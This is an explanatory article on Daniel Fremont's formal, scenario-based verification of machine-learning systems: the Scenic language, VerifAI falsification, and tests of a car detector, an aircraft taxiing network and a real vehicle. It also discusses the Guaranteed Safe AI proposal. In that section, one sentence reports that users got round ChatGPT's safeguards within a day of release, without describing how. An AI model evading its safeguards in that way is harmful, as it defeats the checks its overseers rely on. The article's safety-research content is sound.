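# Daniel Fremont on the formal, scenario-based verification of systems that use machine learning

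## Fremont's case for formal methods in AI safety

Daniel Fremont is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at UC Santa Cruz. He works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, testing, proving and building systems, and applies them mostly to cars, aircraft and robots that rely on machine learning. He took a first degree in mathematics and physics at MIT and a doctorate in Logic and the Methodology of Science at Berkeley, according to his UC Santa Cruz biography. His 2019 dissertation was on algorithmic improvisation, which means building systems that behave randomly but within proven limits. Several of the early papers concerned machine-made music. The same project produced Scenic, a programming language for describing the situations a car or aircraft may meet, according to his UC Santa Cruz research page. A Scenic program also allows random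 variation within fixed constraints, but it varies cars and pedestrians instead of notes. Nearly all of this work is joint, most of it with Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley.

### Proof, testing and falsification

A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a car or an aircraft, in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data. In a self-driving car, that component is typically the perception software, a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions. Analysing such a machine formally requires a specification and an environment model. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do, in a form that a computer can check. The environment model is a precise description of the surroundings in which the designers expect the system to work.

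Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at no more than 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its specification requires it to always stop at least 2 metres short of anyone on the crossing. In the environment model, the road is dry enough for the brakes to slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and nobody steps out once the car is within 17 metres. The car takes half a second to react, so it covers at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before it brakes and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while it brakes, for a total of 15 metres. So if the perception software has reported everyone on the crossing by the time the car is 17 metres away, the car satisfies its specification. This small proof covers every pedestrian, every speed up to the limit and every hour of the day, as long as the assumptions hold.

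In testing, engineers run the car through particular situations, on a road or in a simulator, and check each time whether it meets the specification. Five hundred clean runs show that the car met the specification in those five hundred situations. If the engineers drew the situations at random, the runs also provide a statistical estimate for the rest. Falsification is an automated search for situations in which the system violates its specification. After each run, the search program measures how close the car came to a violation and uses the result to choose the next situation, such as one with a lower sun or a pedestrian in a darker coat. It may eventually find a situation where the software reports the pedestrian only at 12 metres. Finding a violation proves that the system does not always meet its specification. If the search finds none, violations may still exist, but the result is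 better evidence that the system meets its specification than the same number of arbitrary tests would be.

Fremont counts all three as formal methods. He defines the field to include testing "in a principled way" where full verification is intractable, and he describes his group's current projects as a move from testing towards full verification.

### The argument of 2021

*Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) was presented at the Design Automation Conference, which centers on chip design. Forecasts that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020 had just failed. The paper argues that safety was the main reason and that formal methods would be essential to solving the problem.

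Fremont and colleagues start from the number of situations a car can meet. Even at the pedestrian crossing, a tester could vary the speed of the car, the pedestrian's starting point, pace and moment of stepping out, the height of the sun and the colour of the coat. Fifty values for each of those six quantities make more than 15 billion runs. Real traffic adds unpredictable drivers, and a single camera gives the network an input with millions of dimensions. They therefore prefer to describe situations by meaningful features, such as the positions of objects, instead of by pixels. This leaves far fewer possibilities, but still too many to test them all. Random sampling does not solve the problem either, because cars scattered at random over a road mostly form arrangements that are unrealistic or physically impossible. Scenic exists to give tests the structure they need.

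Their next premise is that learned perception is a black box. An engineer can read the equations of a braking controller, but a large neural network has nothing comparably readable. They consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify that such a component will behave safely on the road. They point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and to real accidents in which the evidence suggests that perception was partly at fault. Engineers usually test a network by scoring it on data held back from training, but that score is an average over the data and doesn't guarantee safe behavior in a particular situation, such as an evening drive with the sun in the camera lens.

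Fremont and his coauthors argue, in what they label an opinion, that safety should be guaranteed against "reasonably complete scenarios". Their two premises don't require this, since one could accept both and conclude that companies should simply drive more test miles. The proposal also depends heavily on a phrase they leave undefined, and any list of situations is complete only relative to what its writers thought of. But outsiders can inspect such a list. A critic can notice that an environment model contains no cyclists at night, which a mileage total wouldn't reveal.

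Mathematical analysis needs mathematical inputs, so designers must formally describe the specification and the environment before they can guarantee anything. They need tools for this and for the verification, synthesis and monitoring during operation that follow. Fremont and his co-authors want specifications that go beyond true or false by quantifying risk and ranking objectives for when rules conflict. For verification, they rely mainly on simulation guided by a formal model, which they run with VerifAI, their falsification toolkit.

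Synthesis means building a component so that it is correct from the start. Chip designers have long done this, using software that turns a high-level description into a circuit and a separate check that the two are equivalent. Cars are far more heterogeneous than circuits, and Fremont and his coauthors call the goal extremely challenging. For learned components, they propose a loop in which a verifier finds a failure, developers add similar cases to the training data, and the network is retrained. They had already tried this on an aircraft taxiing system. They say the retrained component has stronger guarantees, but "guarantees" is too strong a word, because retraining can remove the failures the search found but proves nothing about those it missed. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and build a controller that stays safe despite a stated range of perception errors.

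One objection is that a guarantee holds only for the modelled environment. If ice on the approach to the crossing means the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance doubles to 30 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian even though the proof is valid. Fremont and colleagues concede this, and ask what should happen when a car leaves its operational design domain, the industry's term for the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate.

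They propose a monitor and a safe fallback. The monitor checks, while the car is driving, whether the assumptions still hold. Ideally, a tool would derive the monitor automatically, using the car's design and models of its sensors to work out which sensor readings are compatible with guaranteed safety. When the car is about to leave its domain, the monitor triggers the fallback, which is either a manoeuvre that protects people but abandons the journey or a call to a human supervisor. The fallback may break a minor rule to keep a major one, for instance by stopping in a no-parking zone.

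This is a sensible answer, but it mostly shifts the difficulty elsewhere. A monitor can test only what the sensors measure, and the authors name good sensor models and low false-alarm rates as the major challenge. The fallback also has to work when the original environment model has failed, so its guarantee needs a second, weaker set of assumptions. The best reason to think such a set can be found is that stopping a car is much simpler than driving one across a city.

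The other objection is that existing proof methods, in the paper's words, "do not scale to systems with complex ML perception components", which are the components that cause the worry. The paper's answer is to reason about one component at a time. Each component gets a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. At the crossing, the braking controller's contract assumes a report by 17 metres and guarantees a stop 2 metres short, which the calculation above proves. The perception software's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens and guarantee the report. Together, the two contracts would guarantee that the car stops 2 metres short in daylight with a clean lens.

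Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the idea with an everyday example, from an account of other researchers' work. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. This requires knowing the maximum error. For a large neural network, that figure will usually come from tests, so the safety argument is only as reliable as those tests. In 2021 the authors offered the approach as a belief about where progress would come from, without a worked result for a whole car. ScenicProver, a later tool that combines proofs with tests, is an attempt at such a result.

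### Crash rates since 2021

One premise of the paper is now dated: Fremont and colleagues wrote that the "crash/disengagement rate per mile" of autonomous vehicles was still much higher than that of human drivers. A disengagement is when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. They cited a February 2021 trade-press report on California's figures and a 2016 RAND study. The measure was always awkward because human drivers have no disengagements.

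*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the robotaxis of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published the study in July 2026. The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report even the most minor scrapes, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that only 22% met this standard, including the doubtful cases.

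Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The gap was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. There was almost no gap in Austin, though Waymo's rate there is based on two crashes. Crashes with injuries were 81% rarer, in part because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets through June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries than its human benchmark.

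So the premise no longer holds for Waymo. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it holds for other fleets, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers criticise this lack of data in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

This makes the argument for formal methods somewhat less urgent, but the argument did not rest on crash rates alone. Waymo's cars were involved in no fatal crashes during the study period, but this is limited evidence about how deadly they are. Human drivers in the study were involved in roughly one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a fleet twice as deadly would still have about a one-in-nine chance of driving 50 million miles without one. Waymo itself considers even its present mileage too small for a significant result on deaths. Past miles are also a weak guide to performance in a new city or with a new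 version of the software. Teoh and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to future locations or other companies, and that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

In one respect, the data are less favorable to Fremont and colleagues. Waymo decides whether to release a new version using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety requirement. Its public account of that process covers acceptance criteria, metrics and validation tests, but not proofs. The company's fleet has apparently achieved crash rates well below those of human drivers without a published formal guarantee for the whole vehicle. If formal methods are essential, as the three authors believed, they must be needed for assurance about rare and new situations, not for being safer than the average driver.

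### Advanced AI

Fremont appears to have made no public statement on language models, extinction risk or the regulation of AI. Others have proposed a similar programme for advanced AI. Its best-known outline is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Seshia but not Fremont. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model (which plays the part of the environment model), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or at least a bound on the probability of a violation. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems, and note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release.

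They cite Fremont's papers on aircraft and cars as examples of environment models that engineers wrote by hand. Engineers can do this where the surroundings are known or controllable. They doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, and propose having AI systems learn or write the models instead. This goes well beyond the driving work, because the environment model then needs checking as well.

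Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They add that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is 37% over a thousand steps, and keeping it at 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand.

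## How Scenic describes scenarios and VerifAI searches them

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced the Scenic language because placing cars on a road at random produces useless tests, in which some cars face sideways and others overlap. An engineer could arrange every scene by hand, but would not produce very many. With Scenic, the engineer specifies the features that matter and lets the rest vary randomly.

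A scene is one arrangement of objects, such as cars at given positions on a road. A scenario is a probability distribution over scenes and over how the agents in them behave. Each Scenic program defines one scenario, and the Scenic tool samples as many scenes from it as the engineer wants. A separate simulator turns each scene into camera images or moving traffic.

### A short program

The program below follows the syntax of the current Scenic tutorial. It describes one car seen from another.

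```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model

ego = new Car
new Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The `model` line loads a library for one simulator, here the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which the early experiments used to render road images. The library defines what a car is, where the roads are and which way traffic flows on them.

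The next line creates the observing car. `ego` is a reserved name for the object from whose viewpoint the simulator renders the scene. The line gives no position or heading, so the car takes the library's defaults, a random point on a road and the direction of traffic there.

The last two lines create the other car. The pair of numbers after `offset by` places it up to 10 metres to either side of the observing car and 20 to 40 metres ahead. `Range(20, 40)` draws a number from that interval, with all values equally likely. The `facing` line turns the car up to 5 degrees either way from the road direction at the car's position. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and on an east–west road the car would stand across the lane.

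`offset by` and `facing` are specifiers, phrases that each set one or more properties of an object. An engineer can combine them in any order, and Scenic determines which property to compute first. Suppose a car stands `left of spot by 0.5`, where `spot` is a point on the kerb. The half metre runs from the kerb to the side of the car, so the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on its model. If the engineer adds a specifier that makes the car a bus, Scenic moves the centre further from the kerb. In an ordinary programming language, the engineer would have to do this calculation separately or write a new function for every combination of properties.

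When two specifiers supply the same property, Scenic follows a fixed order of priority. Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* gives the example of an object `ahead of taxi by 100, on road`. Both specifiers supply an orientation, but `on road` has priority, so on a bend the object lines up with the road beneath it rather than with the taxi.

### Constraints and sampling

The short program does not itself keep the second car on the road, for instance where the road curves. Scenic prevents this with built-in constraints. Objects must lie inside the permitted area and must not overlap, and cars in this library must be visible from the observing car. Engineers can add their own constraints with `require`. If the second car is named `other` and has a 30-degree field of view, `require other can see ego` keeps only the scenes in which that car is oncoming traffic.

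That is a hard constraint, which must hold in every scene. `require[0.5] other can see ego` is a soft constraint, which must hold with a probability of at least 0.5. Scenic enforces the condition with that probability and otherwise ignores it. The guarantee holds only if Scenic makes this choice once per scene and keeps to it through any failed draws. If it chose again on every draw, it would accept too many scenes without an oncoming car.

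To produce a scene, Scenic draws a value for every random quantity and checks the constraints. If any constraint fails, it discards the whole draw and starts again. If a share p of draws passes, a scene takes 1/p draws on average, or 20 draws if 5% pass. Each draw takes little computation because Scenic checks only geometry and renders nothing. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in the longer journal version of *Scenic* that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. If the constraints contradict each other, the sampler never finishes.

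Scenic reduces the number of draws it needs by first removing regions where no draw can succeed. A one-way street, for example, can't contain oncoming traffic. Suppose that 15 of 300 draws pass, and that 200 of the failures put the observing car on a one-way street with no other road nearby. If Scenic removes those streets, 15 of the remaining 100 draws pass. The success rate rises from 5% to 15%, and the average number of draws per accepted scene falls from 20 to about 7. The distribution of accepted scenes stays the same, because every draw that Scenic avoided would have failed.

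Scenic can also prune a strip from each side of the road, because the centre of a car can't be closer to the road's edge than half the car's width. If a car must reach a junction within 10 seconds at no more than 15 metres per second, Scenic can rule out starting points more than 150 metres away. Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Pruning is possible because Scenic forbids most of a program's branches and loops from depending on random values, so the tool can analyse the program's structure in advance.

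### Movement and three dimensions

The 2019 version described only still scenes. The 2022 paper added behaviours, which are small programs that control agents while a simulation runs. This one makes a car follow its lane but brake whenever it comes within 8 metres of the observing car:

```
behavior KeepDistance(gap=8):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < gap:
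        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

At each time step, every behaviour picks an action, the simulator advances the world, and Scenic reads back the new positions and speeds. Because the simulator handles all the physics, Scenic generally can't determine in advance whether a run will satisfy a constraint on events over time, such as a car eventually entering the junction. If the run breaks the constraint, Scenic discards the whole simulation, which wastes far more computation than discarding a still scene.

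Until 2023 Scenic also treated the world as flat and every object as a box seen from above. A robot vacuum cleaner under a table therefore counted as a collision, and a car behind a building could count as visible. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) presented a version that uses the true shapes of objects and traces lines of sight to determine what blocks them. The visibility check matters for training data, because an image whose label lists a completely hidden car trains a network incorrectly. In earlier projects, people removed such images by hand.

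The new version also accepts more complex constraints on how events unfold over time. A single line can require that a crossing car stays hidden until it is within 75 metres, which gives the perception software little time to react. To show what the third dimension makes possible, Vin and colleagues tested a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in furnished rooms. The specification required it to clean a third of the floor within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. Performance fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys the robot violated the specification in 44% of runs.

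### The search loop and the robustness value

Scenic only produces situations, while VerifAI evaluates how a system handles them. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, in *VERIFAI* (2019). The VerifAI documentation lists Fremont as one of the toolkit's seven designers.

VerifAI works in a loop. A sampler chooses values for the features that may vary, such as the speed of a car or the time of day. The simulator runs the system in that situation and returns a record of what happened. A monitor compares the record with the specification and computes a score. VerifAI stores the result, and the sampler chooses the next values, sometimes using the scores so far. The toolkit needs no access to the simulator's inner workings, so engineers can connect it to the simulator they already use.

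The score is the robustness value, a number saying by how much a run satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a specification. Take the specification that a car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from a cyclist. With d(t) for the distance at time t and G for "always", the formula and its robustness value ρ are:

G (d(t) > 2.5)

ρ = min d(t) − 2.5, with the minimum taken over the whole run

Suppose the simulator records distances of 6.0, 3.1, 2.2 and 4.0 metres. The minimum is 2.2, so ρ = 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, and the car violated the specification by 30 centimetres. If the smallest distance in another run is 2.7 metres, ρ is +0.2. That run passes narrowly, so similar situations are a good place to look for a failure. A plain pass or fail would not distinguish this run from one in which the car never came within 20 metres of the cyclist. Other specifications follow similar rules. For "eventually",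 the monitor takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum.

The minimum reflects only the worst moment, so a car that dips to 2.2 metres for an instant gets the same score as one that stays at 2.2 metres for a minute. A score can also stop changing, which leaves the search without guidance. For example, a score that measures how much of the car's area is off the road stays constant once the whole car has left the road, however far the car then travels. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by adding a term for the distance from the road.

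The stored results help to explain failures as well as find them. Fremont and colleagues tested a simple driving program, with no perception software, as it turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The specification was that the two cars always stay more than 5 metres apart. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the program violated the specification in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. The distance between the cars when the light changed mattered most, and the majority of failures occurred when it was between 15 and 25 metres. Further runs at the worst junctions showed both cars merging into the same lane at the same moment.

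### Choosing the next test

VerifAI offers several samplers, including two that don't use the scores. Random sampling draws each value independently, which tends to leave clusters and gaps. A Halton sequence spreads its values evenly by placing each new one in a gap. For the time of day, it might start with noon, 6 am, 6 pm, 3 am and 3 pm.

Cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation use the results of earlier simulations to choose new values. Cross-entropy sampling starts from a broad distribution and shifts it towards the values that have produced low robustness. If the worst runs so far took place at dusk, it draws dusk more often. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried values and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the value that looks most promising, an approach that suits cases where every simulation is slow.

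According to Dreossi and colleagues, samplers that ignore the scores are better for collecting varied failures, while those that use them quickly find many similar ones. A guided search can therefore use all its runs on one weakness and miss another. Its violation rate is also a poor measure of how common failures are, since a rate of 60% may only mean that the search worked well. Random sampling from the scenario does estimate the failure rate, but only for the distribution the engineer wrote.

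External parameters connect these samplers to Scenic. An ordinary `Range(20, 40)` has a fixed distribution, and Scenic draws from it without regard to earlier results. If the engineer writes `VerifaiRange(20, 40)` instead, VerifAI chooses the gap between the cars. Scenic still draws everything else at random and enforces the constraints, so the search can vary the gap without making the cars overlap. The remaining randomness makes the scores noisier, because two runs with the same gap may take place on different roads.

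Searching over gaps, speeds and times of day instead of pixels keeps the search small and produces more useful failures. Pixel attacks typically find tiny changes that no ordinary camera would record, whereas engineers can understand and recreate a failure described by features like these. In one of the first VerifAI experiments, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found that when the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network missed the cones, and the car changed lanes too late and crashed. VerifAI would not have found this failure if the engineers had fixed the vehicle's colour.

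### Language models as authors

Someone who knows both Scenic and the traffic situation has to write each program, which is a fair objection to the approach because a serious test campaign may need hundreds of scenarios. Researchers have responded by having language models write Scenic programs from plain descriptions.

Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, collected 146 descriptions with matching programs and compared thirteen models. A panel of experts rated OpenAI's GPT-4o highest, and a much smaller open model reached about 88% of its score. The paper also cites an earlier project in which 99.9% of the programs written by a small, specially trained model compiled but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation, so compiling is a poor measure of success.

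In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of 123 descriptions, drawn mainly from American crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. Without examples or notes on the syntax, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote no program that ran. With both, and with instructions to reason in steps and build each program piece by piece, it wrote programs that ran in 76% of cases. After people checked how well these programs matched their descriptions, the overall accuracy was 58%. Two earlier methods scored 11% with the same model. The programs that ran usually had the right road layout (91%) but were much less reliable about the other road users (58%), which are the main focus of most tests.

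Giving the model a narrower task works better. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) had GPT-4o mini read crash reports and sketches and fill in a form covering the weather, the road and the vehicles. Ordinary software then turned the form into a Scenic program. The model's entries were 97% to 100% correct, depending on the category, but the method handles only four types of road layout.

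Stronger models have come out since these tests, so success rates are probably higher now and the objection is much weaker. But an expert still has to read the program, because it can run without errors and describe the wrong situation, and the simulation results may not reveal the mistake. Reading twenty lines of Scenic takes much less time than writing them.

### A benchmark built on Scenic

ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, contains 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. A language model drafted each near-accident program in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor repairs. The researchers selected the 200 common scenarios from several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination they left out differs from at least one selected combination in no more than two attributes.

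The benchmark scores driving against 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort, and ranks them because they can conflict. An objective with m others below it has a weight of 2ᵐ, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the objectives it violates. Violating one objective therefore always adds more to the error value than violating everything ranked below it. In a small example with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, a collision alone scores 8, while violating the other three together scores 6. The researchers' ranking agreed with human judgements about which of two manoeuvres was better in 81% of cases. Raters typically agreed with the consensus about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

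They then ran VerifAI on two driving programs, one with hand-written rules and one that had learned by trial and error, with 30 simulations per scenario. In each group of scenarios, between 77% and 99% of runs violated at least one objective. Many of these violations were harmless, because the objectives include smooth acceleration and staying near the middle of the lane. The variety of failures is more informative than the percentages. In one scenario, an oncoming car turns left across the tested car's path. The tested car failed to yield and hit it in one run, and swerved off the road to avoid it in another. Both programs were simple, and the researchers leave testing more advanced ones to future work.

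## Experiments in simulation and on a test track

In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Fremont and his co-authors tried their tools on three systems: a car detector tested only on images from a video game, an aircraft that steered itself along a runway in a flight simulator, and a self-driving car on a real track. The systems' failure rates don't show how well current products work. The more lasting results are about how the researchers traced failures to their causes, and how well failures in simulation predicted failures on the track.

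### SqueezeDet, a car detector

SqueezeDet is a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in a road image. Fremont and colleagues trained and tested it on images from Grand Theft Auto V. They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds. In one test, precision was 86% on sunny images at noon and 73% on rainy images at midnight, while recall stayed at 93% to 94%.

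The main experiment concerned cars that partly hide other cars. Other researchers had produced a training set by taking screenshots while the game's own software drove around. Fremont and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 of these screenshots. They then replaced 250 (5%) of them with Scenic images of overlapping cars and trained the network again. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

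| Training images | Precision, ordinary images | Recall, ordinary images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 4,750 screenshots and 250 Scenic images | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6 points, and performance on ordinary images did not drop. The results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller gain in recall may be due to chance. Recall improved more clearly in a second experiment, which started from Scenic images of two cars in arbitrary positions. Replacing 30% of those images with images of overlapping cars raised recall on overlapping cars from 82% to 90%.

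The researchers also investigated a single mistake, in which the network reported three cars in an image that contained one, seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote variations of the scene in Scenic, each of which kept most features fixed and varied the rest, and rendered 150 images of each. When only the background changed, precision stayed low, at 51%, so the background was not the cause. When the car's model and colour changed, precision rose to 80%. Further variations showed that the viewing angle and the car's distance from the camera also mattered, and that the car's model made little difference when the car was close.

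To address the cause they had found, they replaced 10% of the network's training images with images of close cars of any model. Precision on general test images rose from 83% to 87%, while recall fell by one percentage point. For comparison, they filled the same 10% with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misclassified image, a standard way to enlarge a small dataset. That lowered precision to 79%.

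All the test images came from the same game, and those of overlapping cars came from the same Scenic program as the new training images. The study therefore shows that a few well-chosen images can reduce a known weakness under the conditions they depict. It doesn't show that the detector improved on photographs, although earlier work had found that networks trained on the game's screenshots did well on real images. It also doesn't show whether missing a car or detecting one that wasn't there would have caused a crash, because the detector wasn't controlling a car.

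### TaxiNet, an aircraft on a simulated runway

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, a complete experimental system, in motion. Boeing had developed it for a project of DARPA, the American military research agency. A camera on the right wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is heading. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft.

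Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To make the tests more varied, the researchers let it start up to 8 metres to either side and gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, where it had to stay for the rest of the 30-second run. VerifAI searched six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The Berkeley team did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target gaps in the training data.

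TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs in the X-Plane flight simulator, and it left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers plotted the robustness value of each run against each parameter. Performance was consistently poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also collapsed when the aircraft started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crossed there, and in the simulated images the intersection hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

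The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Bright light could not be the problem, because the system did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. They tested this explanation with an experiment that would be impossible on a real runway. They fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once with the simulator's shadows switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared.

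The fault could still have been in the network or the controller. To find out which, the researchers reran the failed cases but gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures, though a different controller might have tolerated some of those errors.

They retrained the network on images drawn from the Scenic program they had used for testing, keeping the training set the same size. One version used random draws and another used evenly spread draws from a Halton sequence. A third took more of its images from the intersection and the first 400 metres of the runway.

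| Version of the network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on clouds and time of day, but the intersection remained a problem. The third version rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. It failed 14% of all runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

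An appendix to the full version of the paper describes further training of the random-draws network, with 20% more images added to its training set. More images of the general kind raised its pass rate from 82% to 85%. Adding images of the intersection alone, the most obvious remedy, lowered it to 73%. Images drawn from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned left it at 82%. Retraining can therefore make a system worse, which is a risk in the retraining loop that Fremont and his co-authors recommended a year later. After each round, developers have to test the whole range of situations again, including those the system used to handle.

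Because TaxiNet controlled the aircraft, the study shows how errors of perception affect steering, which the SqueezeDet study could not. The percentages apply only to the scenario the researchers wrote. Starting 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees is harder than what most taxiing aircraft face, so 55% is not an estimate of performance in normal use. The study used no real aircraft, and the retrained versions had an advantage because their training and test images came from the same simulator, runway and scenario.

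### A real car and a dummy pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, moved from simulation to a physical vehicle. They tested a Lincoln saloon at GoMentum, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of the open-source driving software led by the Chinese company Baidu. For the simulations, they built a detailed digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs.

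In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly in front could be as little as 40 centimetres from the bumper without violating the specification.

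Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the specification. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but had timings close to those of unsafe tests, and two whose timings were close only to those of safe tests. A motor pulled a dummy across the road on a small platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, which shows why engineers want to use simulation to choose the tests.

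The car made 23 runs. Unsafe behaviour recurred in 5 of the 8 runs of the two unsafe tests, including one collision in which the car inched forward repeatedly and then hit the hesitating dummy. Unsafe behaviour also occurred in 1 of the 15 runs of the five safe tests.

The 23 runs were repeats of only seven tests, and repeats of one test share its timings, so the runs can't be treated as independent. If they could, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. Counted by test, both unsafe tests and one of the five safe ones produced at least one violation. Three tests picked at random from the seven would include both unsafe ones one time in seven. The result is encouraging evidence that simulation can pick out dangerous tests, but weak evidence about how often simulated failures recur in reality. Both unsafe tests also came from the main cluster of simulated failures,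 partly because the track equipment could not easily reproduce failures outside it.

Individual runs differed greatly from their simulations. One of the safe tests had a smallest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in its first run on the track, a very near miss. Its simulated distance was larger than that of one of the two tests the researchers had classed as robustly safe. Another test, run five times, produced smallest distances ranging from 3 to 14 metres.

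The researchers replayed the recorded data and assigned a probable cause to each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In one, the prediction software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, the perception software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and his co-authors were most worried about perception in 2021, and it caused the worst failure, but a method that tested only perception would have missed the other five.

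### Measuring the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. To measure it, the GoMentum researchers re-simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. Two paths that differ by 1 metre at one point, or by 1 second throughout, are a distance of 1 apart.

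The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart on average, while repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 apart. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between repeats came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

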